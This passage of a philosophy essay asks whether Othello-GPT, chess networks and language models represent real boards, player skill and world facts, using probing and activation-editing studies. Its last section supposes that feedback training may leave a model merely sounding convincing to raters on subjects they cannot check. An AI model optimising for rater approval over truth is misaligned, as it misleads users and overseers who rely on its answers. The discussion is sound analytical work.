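Millière and Buckner set out three conditions for representation, citing the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A state must carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent that feature. Williams points out that Harding lets researchers stipulate the task, but Williams wants the training history to determine it. A wrong feature naturally counts as wrong about the board if the task is "find legal moves on this board", but this is much less clear if the task is "predict the next token". Harding's conditions can therefore help show that a network uses a representation without settling whether its content is distal.

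An experimenter can artificially create an error by changing the feature for D5 after the opening C5. The feature then misrepresents the disc there, much as an electrode in the brain might make someone see a light that isn't there.

To find natural errors, researchers could collect ordinary games in which a probe's output for a square doesn't match the real board, and check whether the network's predicted moves fit the real board or the one the probe reports. If they fit the probe's board, the network has probably represented the square wrongly, but if they fit the real board, the error may be in the probe.

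Both the artificial and the natural errors are also possible if the content is proximal. A feature that wrongly marks D5 as "mine" could be misclassifying the moves as ones that leave D5 "mine". So the fact that the network can be wrong does not show that it represents a position.

A clerk's mistake in the transcript causes a different kind of error. Suppose Black opens with C5 and White replies C6, which turns D5 white, but the clerk writes "C5 C4". C4 was also a legal reply, but it would have left D5 black. The network therefore represents D5 as black, which matches the record but not the actual board. This is the closest equivalent of the plywood cow, because the fault is in the input, not the computation. This kind of error is possible only if the game was played on an actual board and the network's features are about that board.

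Training on human games gives some reason to think that a network's internal states could represent real boards. The players looked at real boards when they chose their moves, so a network whose internal states matched those boards would predict the moves better. By Shea's standard, that match could help explain the network's success. This reason is weaker for the random games, since the program that generated them may not have stored a board.

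### Legal moves and expert moves

In random games, a disc that can no longer affect which moves are legal makes no difference to the network's success, but the feature for that disc may still have its content. The feature for D5, for example, could keep the function it acquired in games where D5 mattered, just as a smoke detector in an abandoned house still has the function of detecting smoke.

Predicting expert moves requires more information about the board than predicting which moves are legal, because good players care about corners, future options and the final score. Even a disc that no longer affects legality counts towards the score. But expert moves also depend on the players' skill and habits, and the order of the earlier moves may give clues to these. Training on expert games therefore also rewards a network for keeping information about the history that the position leaves out.

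*Mechanistic Indicators* discusses some evidence of this difference. When Li and colleagues edited one square at a time, the top prediction of the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. In an example from the network trained on championship games, the prediction also depended on distant squares such as C2. The paper suggests the championship-trained network is sensitive to the board as a connected system, as expert players are.

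That may be right, but the championship network also makes more illegal moves, and probes read the board from it less accurately. C2's influence could reflect strategy or features that the network had not separated properly. Although the network's training gives a better reason to expect content about whole boards, its states match those boards less well.

All of these verdicts depend on the network's past, which some philosophers see as a weakness. Landau and Keren describe Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. He has no history of evolution or learning, so on some teleological theories his states have no content. A file of random numbers could also match Othello-GPT's 25 million parameters exactly by chance. It would predict the same moves and respond to the same edits, but no training would have given its states a function.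 Shea's theory allows Swampman to acquire content as he learns from feedback, but a network with fixed parameters never would. Anyone who thinks the two files must represent the same thing needs a theory based only on how the network works now. That theory couldn't use training history to decide between two subjects with the same structure, such as tic-tac-toe and the game of making 15.

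## What changes when the training data is ordinary language

Like Othello-GPT, large language models learn by predicting the next token. If Othello-GPT's states can be about a board it never encountered, a language model's states might be about Poland or coconuts. But some differences between ordinary text and a list of moves make distal content harder for a model to acquire, while others make it easier to identify if the model has it.

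### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller's octopus learns the statistics of two castaways' telegraph signals and can then answer in place of one of them. Williams points out that their own question was whether language models understand language, but the same reasoning applies to what a model's states represent:

1. A model trained only on text receives signs and the statistical relations between them.
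2. From these, it can learn only how signs relate to other signs.
3. To represent coconuts, it would also need some connection with coconuts.
4. So it does not represent coconuts.

The board results cast doubt on the second premise. Othello-GPT's features track the colour of the disc on D5, a square that no token names, because that colour affects which tokens can come next. The octopus could do something similar. Suppose one castaway reports each fish she adds to her store and each one she eats, but never the total. She can't eat a fish when the store is empty, so the octopus would predict her messages better if it kept count.

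The seriousness of the threat depends on what counts as a relation between signs. If the premise means that a model can learn only which signs tend to occur together, the board results refute it. If a relation between signs can be anything computable from them, the results don't refute the premise, because the position and the number of fish can both be computed from the record.

The third premise is unaffected. The octopus would keep the same count if the messages were about coconuts, just as records of tic-tac-toe could equally be records of the game of making 15. Williams adds that the thought experiment is most persuasive to people who assume that only causal or informational relations can connect a state to the world.

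### Text leaves the world open

In Othello, the state map φ gives exactly one position for each legal list of moves. Ordinary text has no such map. At best, a text x makes some states of the world w more probable than others:

Othello: position = φ(moves)

Text: P(w | x)

Ordinary text doesn't determine the state of the world the way an Othello transcript determines the state of the board. The disc on D5 is always black after the moves C5 C6 D6. But if a model is trained on the sentence "Marta put her keys in the drawer", the keys may be in the drawer, Marta may have moved them since, or the writer may have been mistaken, lying or writing fiction.

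This makes distal content harder to acquire. If Othello-GPT gets D5 wrong, it will often predict an illegal move soon afterwards, and training will correct the error. A model that is wrong about Marta's keys may never be trained on another sentence that depends on them. Williams notes that people often talk about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

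The same openness makes distal content easier to distinguish from proximal content. The case against distal content in Othello relied on the fact that, given the rules, the same list of moves cannot be right about the board on one occasion and wrong on another. A sentence such as "The keys are in the drawer", however, may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. A state about the keys would become false along with the sentence, while a state about the sentence itself would not.

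The state of the drawer also does not correspond one to one with a class of texts, whereas a reachable position does correspond one to one with a class of move lists. Since a model can match the text without matching the world, or the world without matching the text, an experimenter can ask which match its success depends on.

### Moves and reports

A move changes the position, while a sentence usually reports what is already the case. "C5" is neither true nor false when Black plays it. It can be false only as a record of the game, if a clerk writes "C5" when Black played something else.

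Ordinary language also differs from game records in the direction of causation. The moves in a game bring about the position, but when someone sees a cow and writes "there is a cow in the field", the cow helps to bring about the sentence. Reports are therefore more like perception than game records are. This helps the case for representation on theories like Neander's, which require a state to be caused by what it represents, although the causal chain from the cow is long and passes through a person.

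Some language works more like a move. A promise creates an obligation, and a line in a computer program changes what is in the computer's memory. Conversely, some game records contain reports. The usual claim about transcript models is that no human description of the board enters their training data, and whether this is true depends on the notation:

| Move | Standard notation | Coordinate notation |
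|---|---|---|
| Bishop from f1 to b5 | Bb5 | f1b5 |
| Pawn on e4 captures on d5 | exd5 | e4d5 |
| Queen on h5 captures on f7, giving checkmate | Qxf7# | h5f7 |
| White castles on the king's side | O-O | e1g1 |
| Pawn on e7 moves to e8 and becomes a queen | e8=Q | e7e8q |

Standard notation names the piece that moved, unless it is a pawn, and marks captures, checks and checkmate. "Qxf7#" therefore describes part of the board, because it records that a queen captured an enemy piece on f7 and gave checkmate. Coordinate notation gives the squares a piece moved from and to, and names a piece only when a pawn promotes.

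The claim is therefore true of Othello-GPT, whose tokens are arbitrary labels, and nearly true of chess models that use coordinates. It is false of Karvonen's networks, which take standard notation as input, one character at a time. When a probe finds a knight on f3 in one of these networks, the input may have included "Nf3" a few moves earlier.

Those networks still had to infer a lot. Standard notation usually leaves out the starting square, so a reader needs to know the board position to tell which square a move has emptied. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* avoided this notation for a related reason. After e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6, the prompt "B" could refer to the bishop on f1 or the one on c1, whereas "f1" identifies only one piece.

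The same paper includes a direct test of how much such descriptions help. It trained one set of models on coordinates alone and another on coordinates with a letter for the moving piece inserted before a random 15% or 25% of moves. The test games contained no letters. The researchers then gave each model the starting square of the next move and checked whether its top choice of destination was legal:

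| Training games | Coordinates only | With some piece letters |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 97.0% |

The letters helped a great deal when there were few training games, but made little difference when there were many. They seem to have sped up learning without providing anything essential that the moves lacked. They also let the researchers test whether the model could locate a piece. After training on 200,000 games, a model prompted with a piece letter output the square of a suitable piece at least 99.6% of the time.

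Letters may matter more for meaning than for accuracy, because chess players already use "N" to refer to knights. Grindrod argues that a language model's outputs can be meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists, even if the model's internal states have no content of their own. On this view, "Nf3" refers to a knight move when a network prints it, whatever the network's activations represent. The argument covers only outputs, so it doesn't settle whether the activations represent the board.

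### Beakers and robots

*Tracking World States with Language Models* cites two studies of domains between games and ordinary text. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas examined BART and T5, two models pretrained on general text, using short passages about beakers of coloured liquid and transcripts of text adventure games. A passage might describe what is in each beaker and then give instructions to empty or mix some of them. Linear probes could read the current state of the objects from the models' activations, though with many more errors than the best Othello probes.

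Li, Nye and Andreas also combined activations from two versions of a passage, one in which the first beaker is emptied and one in which the second is. The model's continuations then tended to fit a situation in which both beakers were empty, which neither passage described. This is the closest text equivalent to editing a board feature.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2024) trained a model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text contained examples of the grid before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself. The text never included the grid's intermediate states, but probes could read them from the model's activations, with accuracy that increased during training.

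Jin and Rinard then tested how much of the program interpretation was done by the probe. They changed what the commands meant, calculated where the robot would go under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read those states from the same activations. The new probes did worse. If the original probes had been interpreting the programs themselves, the new probes should have learned the altered meanings about as easily. The same kind of wrong-rules control would be useful for Othello.

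These studies show that results like the board results also occur outside games. They do less to separate proximal from distal content, because the passage determines what is in the beakers and the program determines where the robot goes. Someone who thinks that Othello-GPT represents only a pattern in the moves can likewise say that these models represent only what follows from their text. The text and the world can differ when something can happen that the text leaves out or gets wrong, and using words instead of moves does not guarantee that.

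### Closed games and sparse text

Othello is also unusual because its world is small and its training data covers it densely. Nothing off the board affects which moves are legal. Twenty million random games contain about 1.2 billion moves on the same 64 squares, so every common arrangement of discs along a line appears many times, with many different arrangements on the rest of the board.

Ordinary text describes far more situations than game transcripts do, and most of them come up rarely. A model can often predict the next word from what usually happens. If Marta pours coffee into a cup, the coffee is usually in the cup, and a model needs to track the scene only when something is odd, such as the cup being upside down. There is also no fixed list of relevant background facts, so no short program can check a model's representation of the scene.

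Human chess games lie in between. Walker and Lyons compare them with observations of the physical world, which cover only a small part of what the laws of physics allow. Their networks, though not transcript models, show why familiar data can be misleading. Accuracy on human games largely stopped improving once the networks reached about 18 million parameters, but on random games cut to the same lengths, differences between the designs remained at about 43 million.

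A model's internal state that matches the world in familiar cases may be tracking what is typical rather than the actual situation, and researchers need unusual cases to tell the difference. In chess, they can get millions of these by generating random games. For text, someone has to write them, and it is hard to know how unusual they are for a model trained on much of the internet.

### Chess in a general language model

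General language models learn about chess from human descriptions, such as rules, commentary and written positions, as well as from game records. *Tracking World States with Language Models* gave GPT-4o 10,000 real games, cut to between 5 and 50 moves, and asked it to write out the final position of each. The researchers then played four random legal moves from the position GPT-4o wrote and checked whether the same moves were legal on the real board. They were legal about 60% of the time in the best-scoring group of games and 1.5% in the worst, and accuracy fell as the games got longer.

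GPT-5 did much better on a somewhat easier task. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 language models on 3,500 chess questions without tools. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 correctly answered 97% of the 1,100 questions about basic rules and positions. These questions came from 11 tasks, and in three of them the model had to track the position through up to 15 moves from a given start and report the result. If the tasks were the same size, GPT-5 got at least about 87% of these tracking questions right, even if it made all of its mistakes there.

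Reasoning raised GPT-5's score across the whole benchmark from 44.0% to 79.3%, and its output from 1,200 to about 9,100 tokens per question. With reasoning, its errors still included misplaced knights and pieces that did not exist. Wen and colleagues found that scores rose significantly when they added a list of the pieces to the question.

A model that reasons in writing can update the position one move at a time and read back what it wrote, so it isn't limited by its number of layers the way Othello-GPT is. But part of the board is then in the text, in a notation people invented for describing boards, so a correct final position shows less about the model's internal states than a legal move from Othello-GPT does.

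*HalluWorld* (2026) includes questions that help separate the steps. Some show a board and ask about the current position, such as whether White can capture a certain pawn. Others ask what would be true after one or two more moves. A model that answers only the first kind correctly can read a position but has trouble updating it.

### The players behind the moves

Chess records also contain evidence of the players' skill, which the moves do not determine. Strong players tend to make better moves than weak ones, so a model can improve its predictions by estimating that skill. But a weak player may play one game well, and players of different strengths may make the same moves throughout a game.

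Karvonen tested whether his chess networks make such an estimate. The game records they learned from did not include the players' Elo ratings, which measure skill. He trained linear probes on activations from turns 25 to 35. One probe predicted White's rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Since most of the ratings lay between 1550 and 1900, he also trained probes to sort players into those below 1550 and those above 2050:

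| Network | Trained | Same design, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes peaked earlier. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and some possible moves, separately estimates skill, and then uses that estimate in predicting the move.

He tested this by editing the activations. For one version of the edit, he averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other. For another, he used the difference between the probe's directions for high and low skill. He then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. These are the network's win rates:

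| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the skill vector made the networks play badly, but more than 98% of their moves remained legal. Karvonen suggests that the gains from adding the vector were large after 20 random moves because a network continues such a game as weak players would, and the vector corrects this.

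The players' skill is a better candidate for distal content than the board position in two respects. Skill helps to cause the moves, as a cow helps to cause the pattern on the retina, and the moves don't determine it. A network could therefore process a game perfectly and still be wrong about how skilled the players are.

A sceptic can say that the feature represents only the quality of the moves so far, not the players' skill. After a random opening, the feature is wrong if it indicates weak players, because no weak player chose those moves, but right if it indicates poor moves. Training gives some support to the view that it represents skill, because the quality of past moves helps to predict later ones only if something, such as the players' skill, connects them.

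The feature might instead represent how good the coming moves will be. The edits fit that reading equally well, since adding the vector improves the moves. One test is to measure the feature after a single blunder in a long, otherwise excellent game. If it represents the player's skill, it should change very little, since one mistake is weak evidence of low skill, but if it represents the quality of the latest moves, it should fall sharply.

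### What people notice and believe

People produce both texts and game records, but the content of a text depends more on what those people notice and believe. If a chess player overlooks a bishop, the record still determines where it is. If nobody notices a feature of the world, it may never appear in a text, and if everyone is wrong about it, the texts will be wrong too.

Many European maps of the seventeenth century showed California as an island. A model trained only on texts from that time might develop internal states that match the mistaken map better than the real coastline. Less dramatic versions of this could explain some of the structure found in language models, such as states for colour words that are arranged similarly to the colours themselves. Williams suggests that a model may really be using the statistics of words like "turquoise" and "navy", which happen to match the colours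 because people use colour words in an orderly way.

He discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) that comes close to testing this for maps. They edited two language models so that the activations for a city implied the wrong latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Edits towards the right coordinates helped only slightly. This is evidence that the models use the map-like structure, but they did not compare it with a rival explanation, such as the models relying on how often the names of cities and countries occur together.

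Even if a model did inherit its map from human beliefs, the map would not have to be about those beliefs. A mapmaker who accurately copied travellers' reports and drew California as an island was still wrong about California. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière give this example and regard a language model as one more link in the chain of testimony.

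One weakness of the comparison is that a person who first hears about uranium can already think about metals, danger and other people, and uses those thoughts to make sense of the new word. A model would have to get all of its content from testimony, and the question at issue is whether it can get any that way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to a related worry with a thought experiment about a "sensorigraph", an implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A network that learned to predict millions of these recordings would have much richer data than a language model, but still only recordings. They conclude that language models, image models and this imaginary network differ in how much information about the world reaches them, but that none has direct access to the world. On this view, the fact that text is connected to the world through people is not by itself a reason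 to deny that models trained on text have distal content.

### Warsaw and Kraków

In Williams's example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people know, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

He uses the training history to decide between these tasks, so a model trained only to predict the next token succeeds when it outputs "Warsaw". If the most common sentence is false, this training reinforces it as readily as it would a true one.

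The training task does not determine how a model performs it. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it computed the colours of discs in the process. Williams allows that a language model could likewise use the real capital as a step towards predicting text. For example, if a passage seems to come from someone who is bad at geography, the model could start from the right capital and then shift its prediction away from it. The model would then be combining a fact about the world with an estimate of the author, much as the chess networks seem to combine the board with an estimate of skill.

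Alternatively, the model could rely on links between words. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their activations. In one example, the vector changed a model's output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The vector could stand for the relation between a country and its capital, or for a relation between two sets of words that people often use together.

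If Poland changed its capital, the state that produces "Warsaw" would be wrong as a representation of Poland but still right as a representation of what people write. Random Othello games don't separate truth from successful prediction in this way, because a state that is wrong about a relevant disc also leads to wrong predictions.

Next-token training therefore rewards a language model for predicting what people believe, even where those beliefs are false. But people's beliefs are usually true, at least on matters such as capitals, and the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland explains what millions of people write. Tracking that fact may be the simplest way to predict all those sentences, just as tracking one disc helps to predict many different moves.

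### Feedback from people

Most chatbots go through further training that can reward true answers directly. People compare several responses to the same prompt and rank them by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. If people prefer an answer because it is true, its truth helps shape the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière, and separately Williams, argue that such a model can acquire the task of getting facts right, so that answering "Warsaw" would be a failure if Poland's capital had moved.

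One could object that the model's task is to please raters. The training algorithm uses a prediction of what raters would prefer and never checks an answer against the facts about Poland. If Poland moved its capital, a rater who had not heard the news would still approve of "Warsaw".

One possible reply draws on the example of frogs, which snap at small dark things and sometimes catch a pellet, but kept the habit because it usually brought them food. If raters usually approve of answers because they have checked them, their occasional mistakes do not change what the training is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a representation need not even be reliable. An animal may often react to a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but its alarm state is still about predators.

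This reply works only where raters can recognise the truth. They can look up a country's capital, but they may be unable to judge a subtle claim about medieval law, and then training rewards whatever sounds right. The same model's task could therefore be to be accurate on some subjects and only to be convincing on others.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt, like feedback, can provide such a standard, though only temporarily. For instance, a prompt might give examples of colour words with their numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour. They also argue that training on pictures is not enough. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, was trained on many pictures of cows, but in their view nothing in its training gave it the task of being right about the world.

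Othello-GPT received no feedback of this kind, though it would be easy to add. A referee could look at a wooden board and reward the network whenever its move was legal there. As long as the game record was accurate, the referee would approve exactly the moves that were legal according to the record, so the training would push the network in much the same direction as before and might hardly change its parameters. But on a theory that derives content from training history, there would now be a much stronger case that the network's features are about the discs on that board.
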